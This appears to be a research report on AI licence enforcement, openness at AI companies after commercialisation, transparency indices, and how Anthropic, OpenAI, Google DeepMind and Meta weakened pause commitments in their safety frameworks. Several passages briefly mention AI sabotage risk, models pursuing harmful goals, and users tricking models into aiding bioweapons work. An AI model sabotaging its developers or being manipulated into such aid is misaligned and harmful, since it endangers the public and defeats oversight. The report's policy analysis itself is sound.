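A contract binds only the people who agree to it. Anyone who downloads Llama or Stable Diffusion from the official page must click to accept the terms. But other people upload copies elsewhere, sometimes with the terms changed or missing. Henderson and Lemley (2024) explain in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that someone who gets a model that way may never have agreed to any terms.

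The owner of a dataset may also not know who uses it. The creators of DukeMTMC and of Labeled Faces in the Wild, the third dataset in the Princeton study, let people download the data without giving any information. Researchers at Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP) had to search papers to find 14 datasets derived from Labeled Faces in the Wild, and suspected that many more existed.

Copyright could solve the first problem, because it binds people who have never agreed to a licence. But Henderson and Lemley doubt that American law gives anyone a copyright in a model's weights. An automated process produces the weights, and copyright requires a human author. The weights also work as instructions for a computer, and copyright does not protect something purely functional. A developer probably owns the software that runs the model, but users can switch to other software.

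A developer could claim copyright in a model's weights by arguing that they contain copies of training data it owns. This would be risky for an AI company, because authors and artists make the same argument when they sue AI companies. If the weights have no copyright, some American courts may refuse to enforce a contract that would create an equivalent right.

Owners have rarely tested these conditions in court. As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its responsible-use terms. People were openly using image generators such as Stable Diffusion to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent, which the terms of nearly all such models prohibit. San Francisco's city attorney, rather than a model developer, sued the operators of websites that made such pictures.

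Copyright owners with a stronger claim have done better. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books it had acquired for training, and a court approved the settlement in July 2026. Those authors had never given permission, so they did not have to rely on a licence whose label had been lost.

McDuff and colleagues argue that restrictions deter misuse even without lawsuits, because companies have legal teams that make sure they comply with licences. That is plausible for large companies, and audits of public GitHub projects would miss this effect because many commercial products keep their code private. But a company's lawyers might conclude that nobody could enforce the terms.

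Some creators have dropped their own restrictions. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, first released its Dolma text dataset under a behavioural-use licence, which bans certain uses, and then switched to a licence without those bans. This allowed it to release the OLMo models, which it had trained on Dolma, under the Apache licence.

A negotiated patent licence, such as the one Broad and Harvard gave Editas, avoids most of these problems. The company signs it and reports who its partners are, and the patent can be enforced even against people who have not signed. But the owner must negotiate with each company separately. That works for a few hundred licences, but no laboratory could negotiate with every programmer who wants to try its model, and many programmers would not bother to ask.

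### Automated checks, gated access and legislation

Software could correct many of these licences. LicenseRec found a suitable licence for 86.4% of the projects whose licence conflicted with a model's. It can't fix a model trained on non-commercial data, because a new licence doesn't lift the restriction on the data, so the application's developer has to choose a different model. LicenseRec also relies on uploaders having labelled their work with the correct licence.

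Jewitt and colleagues want Hugging Face and GitHub to display the licences of everything a model or application builds on, and to warn developers when those licences conflict. They also propose automatically generated "bills of materials" that list each component and its terms. Standard formats for these lists already exist, but no tool fills them in automatically. Only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets, so for most models a licence-checking tool would have no datasets to trace.

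Developers could learn about the restrictions from correct labels, but the labels would not show who was breaking them. A scanner can detect that a project uses a restricted model, but McDuff and colleagues note that it may not be able to detect the purpose. They suggest hidden "fingerprints" that identify a copied model, watermarks in its output, and a public forum for reporting violations. These might help an owner find a breach, but somebody would still have to act on it.

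Jewitt and colleagues recommend that owners who need people to comply use contracts or gated access, which requires users to get approval or accept the terms before downloading. Gating can give the owner an agreement and a list of users, but it makes the release less open, and a single user can still post a copy elsewhere. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers has more control because it can close a user's account. OpenAI closed the account of a developer who had used its model to imitate Dean Phillips, a US presidential candidate. But keeping the weights private prevents outsiders from studying and modifying the model themselves.

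Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures ban harmful uses directly. A statute applies to everyone, regardless of what happened to the label, and private terms can also let companies block competitors or discourage researchers from testing their models. California's AI Transparency Act combines legislation with licence terms. A company that licenses a generative AI system must require its licensees to keep the system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled it. RAIL licences do not give the licensor a legal duty to enforce their conditions.

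## Do AI groups keep publishing and sharing once they have products?

AI companies usually keep publishing some research after they have products, but many stop releasing the details of their best models. Companies tend to release a model openly when that helps the rest of their business. Anything already released under an open licence generally stays available, and an outside foundation can also keep later versions of software open.

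### OpenAI from 2015 to 2025

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit with donors and no product. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work as papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world. Fortune (2015) read this as a response to technology companies, which often published papers but let commercial interests guide their research.

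OpenAI made only a qualified promise to publish and share its work. It encouraged its researchers to publish but did not require it. Its certificate of incorporation said only that it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it was still publishing most of its AI research, but it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future, while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

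In February 2019, OpenAI held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2 because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released the full model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. In 2020 it described GPT-3 in a long paper but kept the weights private and sold access to the model, its first commercial product.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also withheld the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computing, the training data and the training method, citing competition and safety. A month earlier, it had admitted in an essay that its original thinking about openness was wrong and that it no longer believed it should release everything. It also called for a global conversation about how to "fairly share access" to AI systems, though sharing access is a smaller commitment than publishing the weights.

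In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two language models, called gpt-oss, under the permissive Apache licence. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI kept the training data private and did not release the weights of its most capable models. It has also narrowed its promise to share patents. In 2024 it pledged to use its patents only defensively, which protects others from most patent lawsuits but does not give them a licence.

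### Was safety the real reason?

The founders' emails became public because Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued OpenAI in 2024 for abandoning its mission. To show that Musk had never expected full openness, OpenAI (2024) published a January 2016 email from Ilya Sutskever, then its research director. Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk replied "Yup".

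This is good evidence that the safety argument was sincere, because OpenAI had no revenue to protect at the time. Sutskever was answering an article which warned that, if OpenAI gave everything away, someone unscrupulous with enough computers could build an unsafe AI. But in the main text of its post, OpenAI left out the parenthesis that followed the quotation, in which Sutskever added that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Openness helped a new laboratory hire people whom Google could pay far more, and a laboratory would need that help less once it was famous.

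By 2018 OpenAI's founders were also discussing competition. In January Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told Musk that "we don't encourage paper writing", a little over two years after OpenAI had said it would strongly encourage publication, which could also mean blog posts or code. The same day Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Musk's car company Tesla, warned that OpenAI might be helping Google "for free" by doing its research in the open, since Google could copy any advance and apply it on a larger scale. Musk forwarded the email, calling Karpathy "exactly right". The draft charter that OpenAI sent Musk two months later gave only safety and security as reasons to publish less. None of the released emails shows that Karpathy's argument influenced the charter.

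Withholding a training method slows down both rivals and people who would misuse the model, so it is hard to tell the two motives apart from what OpenAI kept secret. Cases where OpenAI considered releasing something are more informative. In October 2022 Sam Altman, the chief executive, emailed the board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers (the email came out in the lawsuit and is reproduced in Willison, 2026). He wanted to do this before Stability AI, which had recently released Stable Diffusion, or someone else did. He thought the release would discourage others from publishing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to raise money.

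Text messages from the same year support this. Heath reports in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* that Sutskever complained that OpenAI was treating open source as a side show and was not going far enough to "really hurt" Stability. Mira Murati, a senior executive, wanted to bring OpenAI's tools to more developers, partly to keep its lead and reduce competition. But she objected to rushing out a model in a couple of weeks just because Stability was about to release a similar one.

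When GPT-4 came out, Sutskever told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for withholding the model's details, though he expected that to change. In early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open model, Altman said OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source.

Safety concerns affected how OpenAI released gpt-oss. It postponed the release for more tests, and trained a version of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity to see what a malicious user could achieve. The evidence suggests that OpenAI had real safety concerns from the start, but by 2022 competition had more influence than safety on whether it released a model. However, the two sides in a lawsuit chose many of the messages in this evidence, and other messages might change this conclusion.

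Musk and OpenAI argued over what OpenAI had promised when their case went to trial in 2026. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that there was no record of a promise to Musk to open-source everything (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Musk's lawyer argued that the founding charter required OpenAI to open-source its technology (Bloomberg Government, *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*). The judge told OpenAI not to take inconsistent positions on whether its name had referred to open source (Lopatto and Robertson, live coverage). The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims (KTVU, *Live updates*). Those claims concerned a charitable trust, so the verdict does not settle whether OpenAI kept its promise to publish.

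### AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3

The AI laboratory Google DeepMind released two versions of its scientific tool AlphaFold on very different terms. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including the small molecules that make up most drugs.

| | AlphaFold 2 | AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Paper in *Nature* | July 2021 | May 2024 |
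| Code for running the model | Same day, under the Apache licence | November 2024, for non-commercial use |
| Weights | Same day; non-commercial at first, any use from January 2022 | November 2024, to academics who apply, for non-commercial use |
| Use by other drug companies | Allowed | Not allowed without a separate deal |

Even the AlphaFold 2 release was incomplete, because DeepMind never published the training code. But anyone could run the model, and after six months DeepMind dropped the non-commercial condition on the weights.

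Between the two papers, Google's parent company, Alphabet, founded Isomorphic Labs to discover drugs with AI. Isomorphic and DeepMind developed AlphaFold 3 together. In January 2024, four months before the AlphaFold 3 paper appeared, Isomorphic signed agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis that could be worth almost $3 billion.

At first, scientists could use DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 only through a website that limited how many predictions they could run each day and which molecules they could test. More than 1,000 people endorsed a letter protesting that *Nature* had published the paper without the code, although the journal's policy normally requires it. *Nature* replied that it wanted companies to keep publishing in peer-reviewed journals. Within days, DeepMind promised to release the code for academic use within six months, and it did.

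DeepMind had also consulted outside experts about biological risks. Those risks might justify checking who applies for the weights, but they don't explain why a university may use the model and a reputable drug company may not. Protecting Isomorphic's business explains that difference better. The protection was short-lived, because Boltz-1, a comparable model that companies could use freely, came out in November 2024.

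DeepMind has restricted its papers as well. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former researchers, that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and now required more people to approve a paper. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues found some evidence that publication fell across the field between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They mention deliberate secrecy and DeepMind's new role in developing the Gemini models as likely causes. Even so, from 2020 to early 2025 DeepMind published more papers on generative AI than any of the six American universities in the study.

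### Meta's open models, and its later closed one

Meta became more open when it first commercialized its language models. In February 2023 it offered LLaMA's weights only to researchers who applied, and only for non-commercial use. Somebody posted them online about a week later. That July, Meta let almost anyone use its successor, Llama 2, commercially for free. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission, and the licence banned certain harmful uses.

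Meta could release its Llama models openly because it made its money from advertising. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said in July 2024 that Meta's business was not selling access to AI models, so releasing Llama did not undercut its revenue the way it would for companies that sold closed models. He also wanted Meta to avoid depending on a rival's technology, as it already did with Apple's phones.

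A year later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source", because of the safety risks of very advanced AI. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory, but did not release its weights. It offered selected partners access through its servers and said it hoped to open later versions. People who had downloaded Llama could keep using it under the old terms.

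Like OpenAI, Meta had both safety and business reasons to share less. It was now spending enormous sums on AI and offering a model directly to other companies, which weakened its earlier reason for giving models away.

### Stable Diffusion and Chatbot Arena

Two university projects became companies that still give away some of their work. In one, researchers at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich developed the method behind Stable Diffusion and published their code. Stability AI supplied much of the computing for the public version in 2022. Several of the researchers worked for Stability and then left to found Black Forest Labs, which launched its FLUX image models in August 2024.

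Chatbot Arena started at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. A visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed AI models and votes for the better one. The site uses the votes to rank the models. The project became the company LMArena in 2025 and soon raised $100 million.

| | Black Forest Labs | LMArena |
|---|---|---|
| What the founders promised | To make advanced image models widely accessible | To keep the leaderboard neutral and open to everyone |
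| What is still open | The original Stable Diffusion; smaller FLUX models under the Apache licence | The original site's code; published sets of conversations and votes; free access to the rankings |
| What is now sold | Access to the best FLUX models, and commercial licences for some downloadable ones | Evaluation services for AI developers and other companies |

Black Forest Labs has become less open with its stronger models. It gives away small, fast models for any use, lets people download a stronger one for non-commercial use, and keeps the best on its own servers. The company has said in general terms that it favours accessible models, but it never said which ones it would release, so these limits don't clearly break a promise.

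LMArena promised neutrality, which is harder to check. Companies advertise their rank on its leaderboard, and it now earns money from some of the companies it ranks. In April 2025, researchers from several universities and Cohere, an AI company on the leaderboard, published *The Leaderboard Illusion*. The paper found that a few large companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. LMArena disputed parts of the analysis and said that any developer could submit several versions. The practice began before LMArena sold evaluations, so revenue from those sales didn't cause it. But the case shows why a ranking's neutrality depends on disclosing the testing rules as well as the votes.

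### Three editions of the Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, is a broader measure of what companies disclose about their foundation models, which are large AI models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), scored ten developers on 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company disclosed the size of its model. Each "yes" earned one point. The questions covered the resources used to build the model, the model itself, and its distribution and use.

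*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. The method changed each time, so the averages aren't directly comparable.

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Source of information | Public documents | Developers' own reports, including new disclosures | Reports from 7 developers; the team's research on the other 6 |
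| Questions | Original 100 | Same 100 | Revised 100 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Average for the six in every edition | 36 | 54 | 43 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |

Much of the improvement in 2024 came from asking developers to prepare reports. They disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 questions each, sometimes simply by confirming that they had not used human workers to create training data. The 2025 edition added questions about how companies obtained data, how people used the models and how companies monitored them after release. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* explains that the team also raised the standard for several answers. A company could therefore lose points without becoming more secretive.

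The same rise and fall appears among the six companies included in all three editions (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), so changes in the sample don't explain the whole pattern. Some companies also stopped disclosing some information. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, although it still scored far higher in 2025 than in 2023.

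The change in ranking is more informative than the averages. Among these six, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth. Refusal to take part can't explain their 2025 positions, because both prepared reports for that edition, and Anthropic scored higher without preparing one.

Releasing a model's weights counts toward only one of the index's 100 questions. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba released the weights of the models that the team assessed in 2025 but averaged 30 points. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, and the top three companies all sold mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues conclude that scores mostly reflect how much priority a company gives to transparency. Business customers may also ask more questions about a model before they buy it, which would give their suppliers a commercial reason to disclose more.

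Training data, computing, how people used the models, and the effects of that use remained among the topics companies disclosed least. This fits the competitive explanation for secrecy, but companies facing copyright lawsuits also have a legal reason to say little about their data. The index began too late to capture the change at OpenAI between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Rishi Bommasani, who led the index, already thought companies were becoming less transparent when the first edition came out, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023).

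### Which safety research companies publish

Companies can publish a lot of safety research and still say little about problems with their products. Strauss and colleagues examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025. They compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six leading American universities, and split credit for joint papers by the number of authors from each institution.

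Safety and reliability were the subject of 16% of the companies' papers on generative AI, compared with 12% of the universities'. The companies concentrated on testing models and on alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers intend. They largely left research on bias to the universities.

The researchers then searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers for words related to risks in real use. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' matched. The companies published about 8 papers on misinformation and 9 on medical uses. The universities published 53 on each, though they also published a little over twice as many papers overall. The companies published 6 papers on persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour, and the universities published 16. None of these papers covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

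Factual and coding errors were an exception. The companies published 24 papers on them and the universities 28, but the subject made up a larger share of the companies' work. Customers notice errors, and a company can advertise its progress in reducing them.

Strauss and colleagues suggest that companies have little reason to publicize harms that might reduce sales or help someone sue them. They also blame concern that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival, which directs attention to the model more than to the product around it. Their data can't show whether companies avoided these topics or studied them and kept the results private. The sample also left out system cards, the documents companies publish with new models, and some of these discuss persuasion. Each category has so few papers that different keywords might noticeably change the gap.

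### Spark and the companies that changed their licences

Openness has lasted longer for some commercial software than for leading AI models. A Berkeley laboratory developed Apache Spark, a program for processing large amounts of data across many computers, and made the code public in 2010. In 2013 Spark's creators gave the project to the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit, and founded the company Databricks to sell services based on it.

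The Apache Software Foundation owns the Spark name and publishes the official versions. Contributors keep the copyright in their own work but give the foundation a licence to distribute it. Databricks can influence Spark by paying people to improve it, but it can't put the official version under a restrictive licence. The Apache licence lets Databricks add private features to its own product, including a faster engine called Photon. Databricks earns money by running the software for customers and selling these additions, so it can profit while Spark remains free.

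Elastic, which makes the search software Elasticsearch, said in 2018 that it had not changed the licence on its open code "and we never will". In 2021 it replaced the Apache licence for new versions with terms that restrict companies' ability to sell the software as an online service. Elastic could do this because it owned the code its employees wrote and had obtained broad rights from outside contributors. MongoDB, a database company, had made a similar change in 2018.

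GitHub's *What’s up with these new not-open source licenses?* explains the commercial pressure on companies to move away from open source licences. These companies gave away a basic product to attract customers, then sold extra features or services. Large cloud companies could host the same free code themselves and win the customers first. GitHub advises developers that a project is less likely to change its licence if it has a nonprofit home, a neutral owner for its name and several major contributors.

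The licence change could not apply to versions of Elasticsearch that were already public. Amazon used the last open version to start a competing project, OpenSearch, which it moved to the nonprofit Linux Foundation in 2024. That same year, Elastic again offered an open-source licence as an option. An open licence therefore lets users continue without the original company, provided somebody has the resources to maintain the code.

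Foundations may deserve only part of the credit for keeping software open. Founders who expect to need tight control over their software are unlikely to give it away, and Databricks might have kept Spark open anyway. But once the foundation had Spark, Databricks could no longer close it. Meta similarly moved PyTorch, its toolkit for building AI, to the Linux Foundation in 2022, so its later decision to keep Muse Spark closed did not affect PyTorch.

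The arrangement is harder to copy for AI models. Many companies can each repair or improve part of a program, but somebody has to pay to train a new model. A foundation could keep Llama 2 available indefinitely, but it would probably need a company to provide the next model.

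## Have AI companies kept their safety commitments under competition?

AI companies have mostly kept the safety commitments that let them continue releasing models and weakened those that might have forced them to stop. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each promised, in different words, to hold back a model if it became too dangerous for their safeguards. All four have since qualified or withdrawn that promise, and at least three tied the change to what competitors might do.

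### How a safety framework works

Anthropic published the first safety framework, a set of rules for testing models and responding to danger, in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments to publish their own, and four more joined later. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve frameworks as of December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that nine of the twelve companies set conditions for halting a model's release and eight for halting its development.

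The company starts by naming a dangerous ability, called a threshold. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), one threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The company then tests its models for that ability. Anthropic promised to run a full set of tests on any model notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. If it couldn't show that the new model was safely below the threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it.

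When a model crosses a threshold, Anthropic must add safeguards. For this threshold, it needed protections that could withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and enough security to stop criminals, though not governments, from stealing the model's weights. Senior managers then decide whether the safeguards are good enough. If the model is ready before the safeguards are, the company has committed to pausing its training or release until they are in place.

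A company can also rewrite its rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the directors. Anthropic doesn't have to publish the new version until the day it takes effect.

### Anthropic's pause commitment from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to make them safe. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, named after the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Its models were then at level 2.

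Anthropic designed the tests to give early warning. It would test a model each time the effective computing power used to train it had grown fourfold, and set the tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the level at which the model would become dangerous. A model that narrowly passed one round therefore should not become dangerous before the next. If a test triggered and the safeguards for the next level were not ready, Anthropic would stop training.

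Under its first policy, Anthropic would measure a model's danger against search engines and textbooks, not against other companies' language models, because counting those might start a "race to the bottom". The policy allowed a substantial loosening of the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe with AI. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company's statement for the British government, called the pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

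Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that in October 2024 Anthropic kept the commitment but widened the exception. In a footnote, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The pause was conditional from then on, although the main text of the 2025 policy still called it "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

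In the same revision, Anthropic loosened its testing rules by extending the longest allowed gap between tests from three months to six and replacing the sixfold margin with informal estimates. In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had finished one round of tests three days late before the revision and that its tests in one area had never been designed to establish the margin. Anthropic had a respectable reason to narrow these promises, since nobody knew how to measure the margin precisely and rushed tests can miss things.

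In 2025 Anthropic weakened two safety commitments shortly before they would have applied. In March it dropped its promise to define the tests for level 4 before it trained a level 3 model. It recorded this in the policy's changelog but not in the summary of changes on its website, a kind of omission that Zhu found to be common. On 14 May it narrowed its security promise by excluding all sophisticated insiders; it had previously excluded only those working for a state. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with level 3 safeguards. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that a bioweapons attack was more likely to come from users who tricked the model into helping.

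The largest change came in February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) divided the company's safeguards into those it would adopt regardless of what others did and more ambitious ones that it recommended to the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the second group, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Protection against theft by governments, which the 2025 policy had required for the most capable models, moved to the second group.

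Version 3.0 still promises a delay in two situations, both involving models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that every competitor with one has the danger under control. A race is most dangerous when a careless company is close behind, but neither promise applies then, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not every competitor is safe.

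Anthropic also raised the capability threshold that triggers another safeguard. Under its 2025 policy, once a model could fully replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to argue in writing that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold but that ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one, doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, but it no longer had to meet the old standard.

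Later edits restored a little of the earlier commitment. In April Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports, which it now publishes every three to six months. That month it also clarified that it could still pause in situations the policy did not cover. A later version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* says that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases, which is very hard to break because it promises only consideration.

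### Clauses about rivals at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

In its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI committed to releasing only models whose risk it rated "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place. The April 2025 revision, described in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, added that the company "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

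OpenAI attached four conditions to that clause. It must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions do limit OpenAI, and the public announcement would be embarrassing. But once a rival's dangerous model is available to everyone, a second one may add little to the overall risk, so the third condition is easiest to meet when competitors are most reckless. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions.

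The same revision removed persuasion from the list of dangers that could block a release. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz found this unconvincing because the first version had classed as critical the ability to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. Another critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the new text explained more clearly how tests and safeguards fit together, but specified so little about how well the safeguards had to work that it "isn't much of a commitment".

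In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said it would pause development or release, or take other precautions, if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready. In February 2025 it added that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Meta made the bluntest promise, saying "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical level of risk and the company could not reduce the danger. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists Meta among four companies that have weakened or voided such pledges. The institute's summary does not quote the replacement text, so the most cautious description is that Meta narrowed its promise.

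| Company | Earlier promise | Later position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause if safeguards fall behind | 2026: delay only if clearly ahead, or if all comparable competitors are safe | Dropped as a general promise |
| OpenAI | 2023: release only models rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards | 2025: may relax requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system | Made conditional |
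| Google DeepMind | 2024: put work on hold or take other precautions | 2025: safeguards may depend on what other developers do | Made conditional |
| Meta | 2025: stop development if a critical risk remains | 2026: weakened or voided, according to the Future of Life Institute | Narrowed |

Competitors can also affect a safety framework through the baseline it uses to measure danger. In the extracts that METR collected, OpenAI compares its models' help with biological weapons to the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. With these baselines, a rival's dangerous release cannot make either company's models look safer. Meta instead asked how far a model would "uniquely" enable an attack. If a rival's model already enabled the same attack, Meta could argue that its own model did not uniquely enable it, so Meta's promise to stop may have depended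 on competitors from the beginning.

### Two attempts to score the companies

Companies could take the precautions in the 2023 White House commitments while continuing to release models. In the study by Wang and colleagues, sixteen companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later.

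Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated sound and pictures, averaging 92%. Eight of the sixteen made no such models and scored well by default, but the other eight still averaged 84%. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which also helps market them.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero and none got full marks. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% is possible, because the average would be below 21% even if the other five companies had each met two of the three indicators. Some of the zeros may only reflect secrecy, since companies have good reasons to keep their security arrangements private. Rewards for outsiders who report flaws were also rare, with an average score of 34%. Secrecy is a poor excuse for that low score, because a reward works only if people know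 about it.

The study has no scores from before the commitments, so it cannot show whether they changed the companies' behavior. The researchers suspect that the first group of companies to sign was already acting in line with the commitments.

The Future of Life Institute's index covers more recent conduct. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies across 37 indicators, including a new one on military use. Five companies completed its survey. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, each choosing how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades.

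Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers wrote that the retreat from pause commitments had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still received the highest framework grade, a B-, because the reviewers also judged how companies identify, analyse and manage risks. Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu, had still not published a framework.

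The institute campaigns on AI risk, and in 2023 organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. Reviewers with other views might well have given different grades. Mistral complained that the method penalises companies that release their weights and leave customers to add their own safety controls. The finding about pause commitments depends less on the reviewers' opinions, at least for Anthropic and OpenAI, because anyone can compare the old and new texts.

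### Would stopping alone have helped?

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. It says that if it paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as reported in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

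The company also argued that its rules should reflect what it had learned. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said that thresholds had turned out much vaguer than it expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.

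Some of the safeguards Anthropic might have needed next were perhaps beyond what any single company could do. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped governments would step in by then, but they had moved slowly.

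Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also argued that the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have meant a ruinous delay. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but came to accept much of this case. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they thought an honest account of its limits was better than a promise it would not keep. They also valued the new risk reports, which cover some models the company uses only internally. But they worried that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the extra disclosure.

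Critics reply that a safety promise matters most when competition makes it hard to keep. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard scaling policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors paying for enormous training runs would not tolerate the cost. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes their prediction and argues that events have confirmed it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that many outsiders believed Anthropic had broken its word. One of Anthropic's board members contrasted the new flexibility with "tying [ourselves] to the mast", but Ulysses had himself tied there because he knew he would want to change course when he heard the Sirens.

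Uncertain test results are a good reason for Anthropic to redesign its tests and thresholds, but a weaker reason to drop the pause, because the old policy already required it to treat a model as dangerous unless the tests showed otherwise. Anthropic's argument about competitors is a stronger reason to drop the pause, but the company knew in 2023 that it had competitors and had decided not to use them as an excuse. It later learned that governments had not acted and that the next safeguards might be too expensive or impossible.

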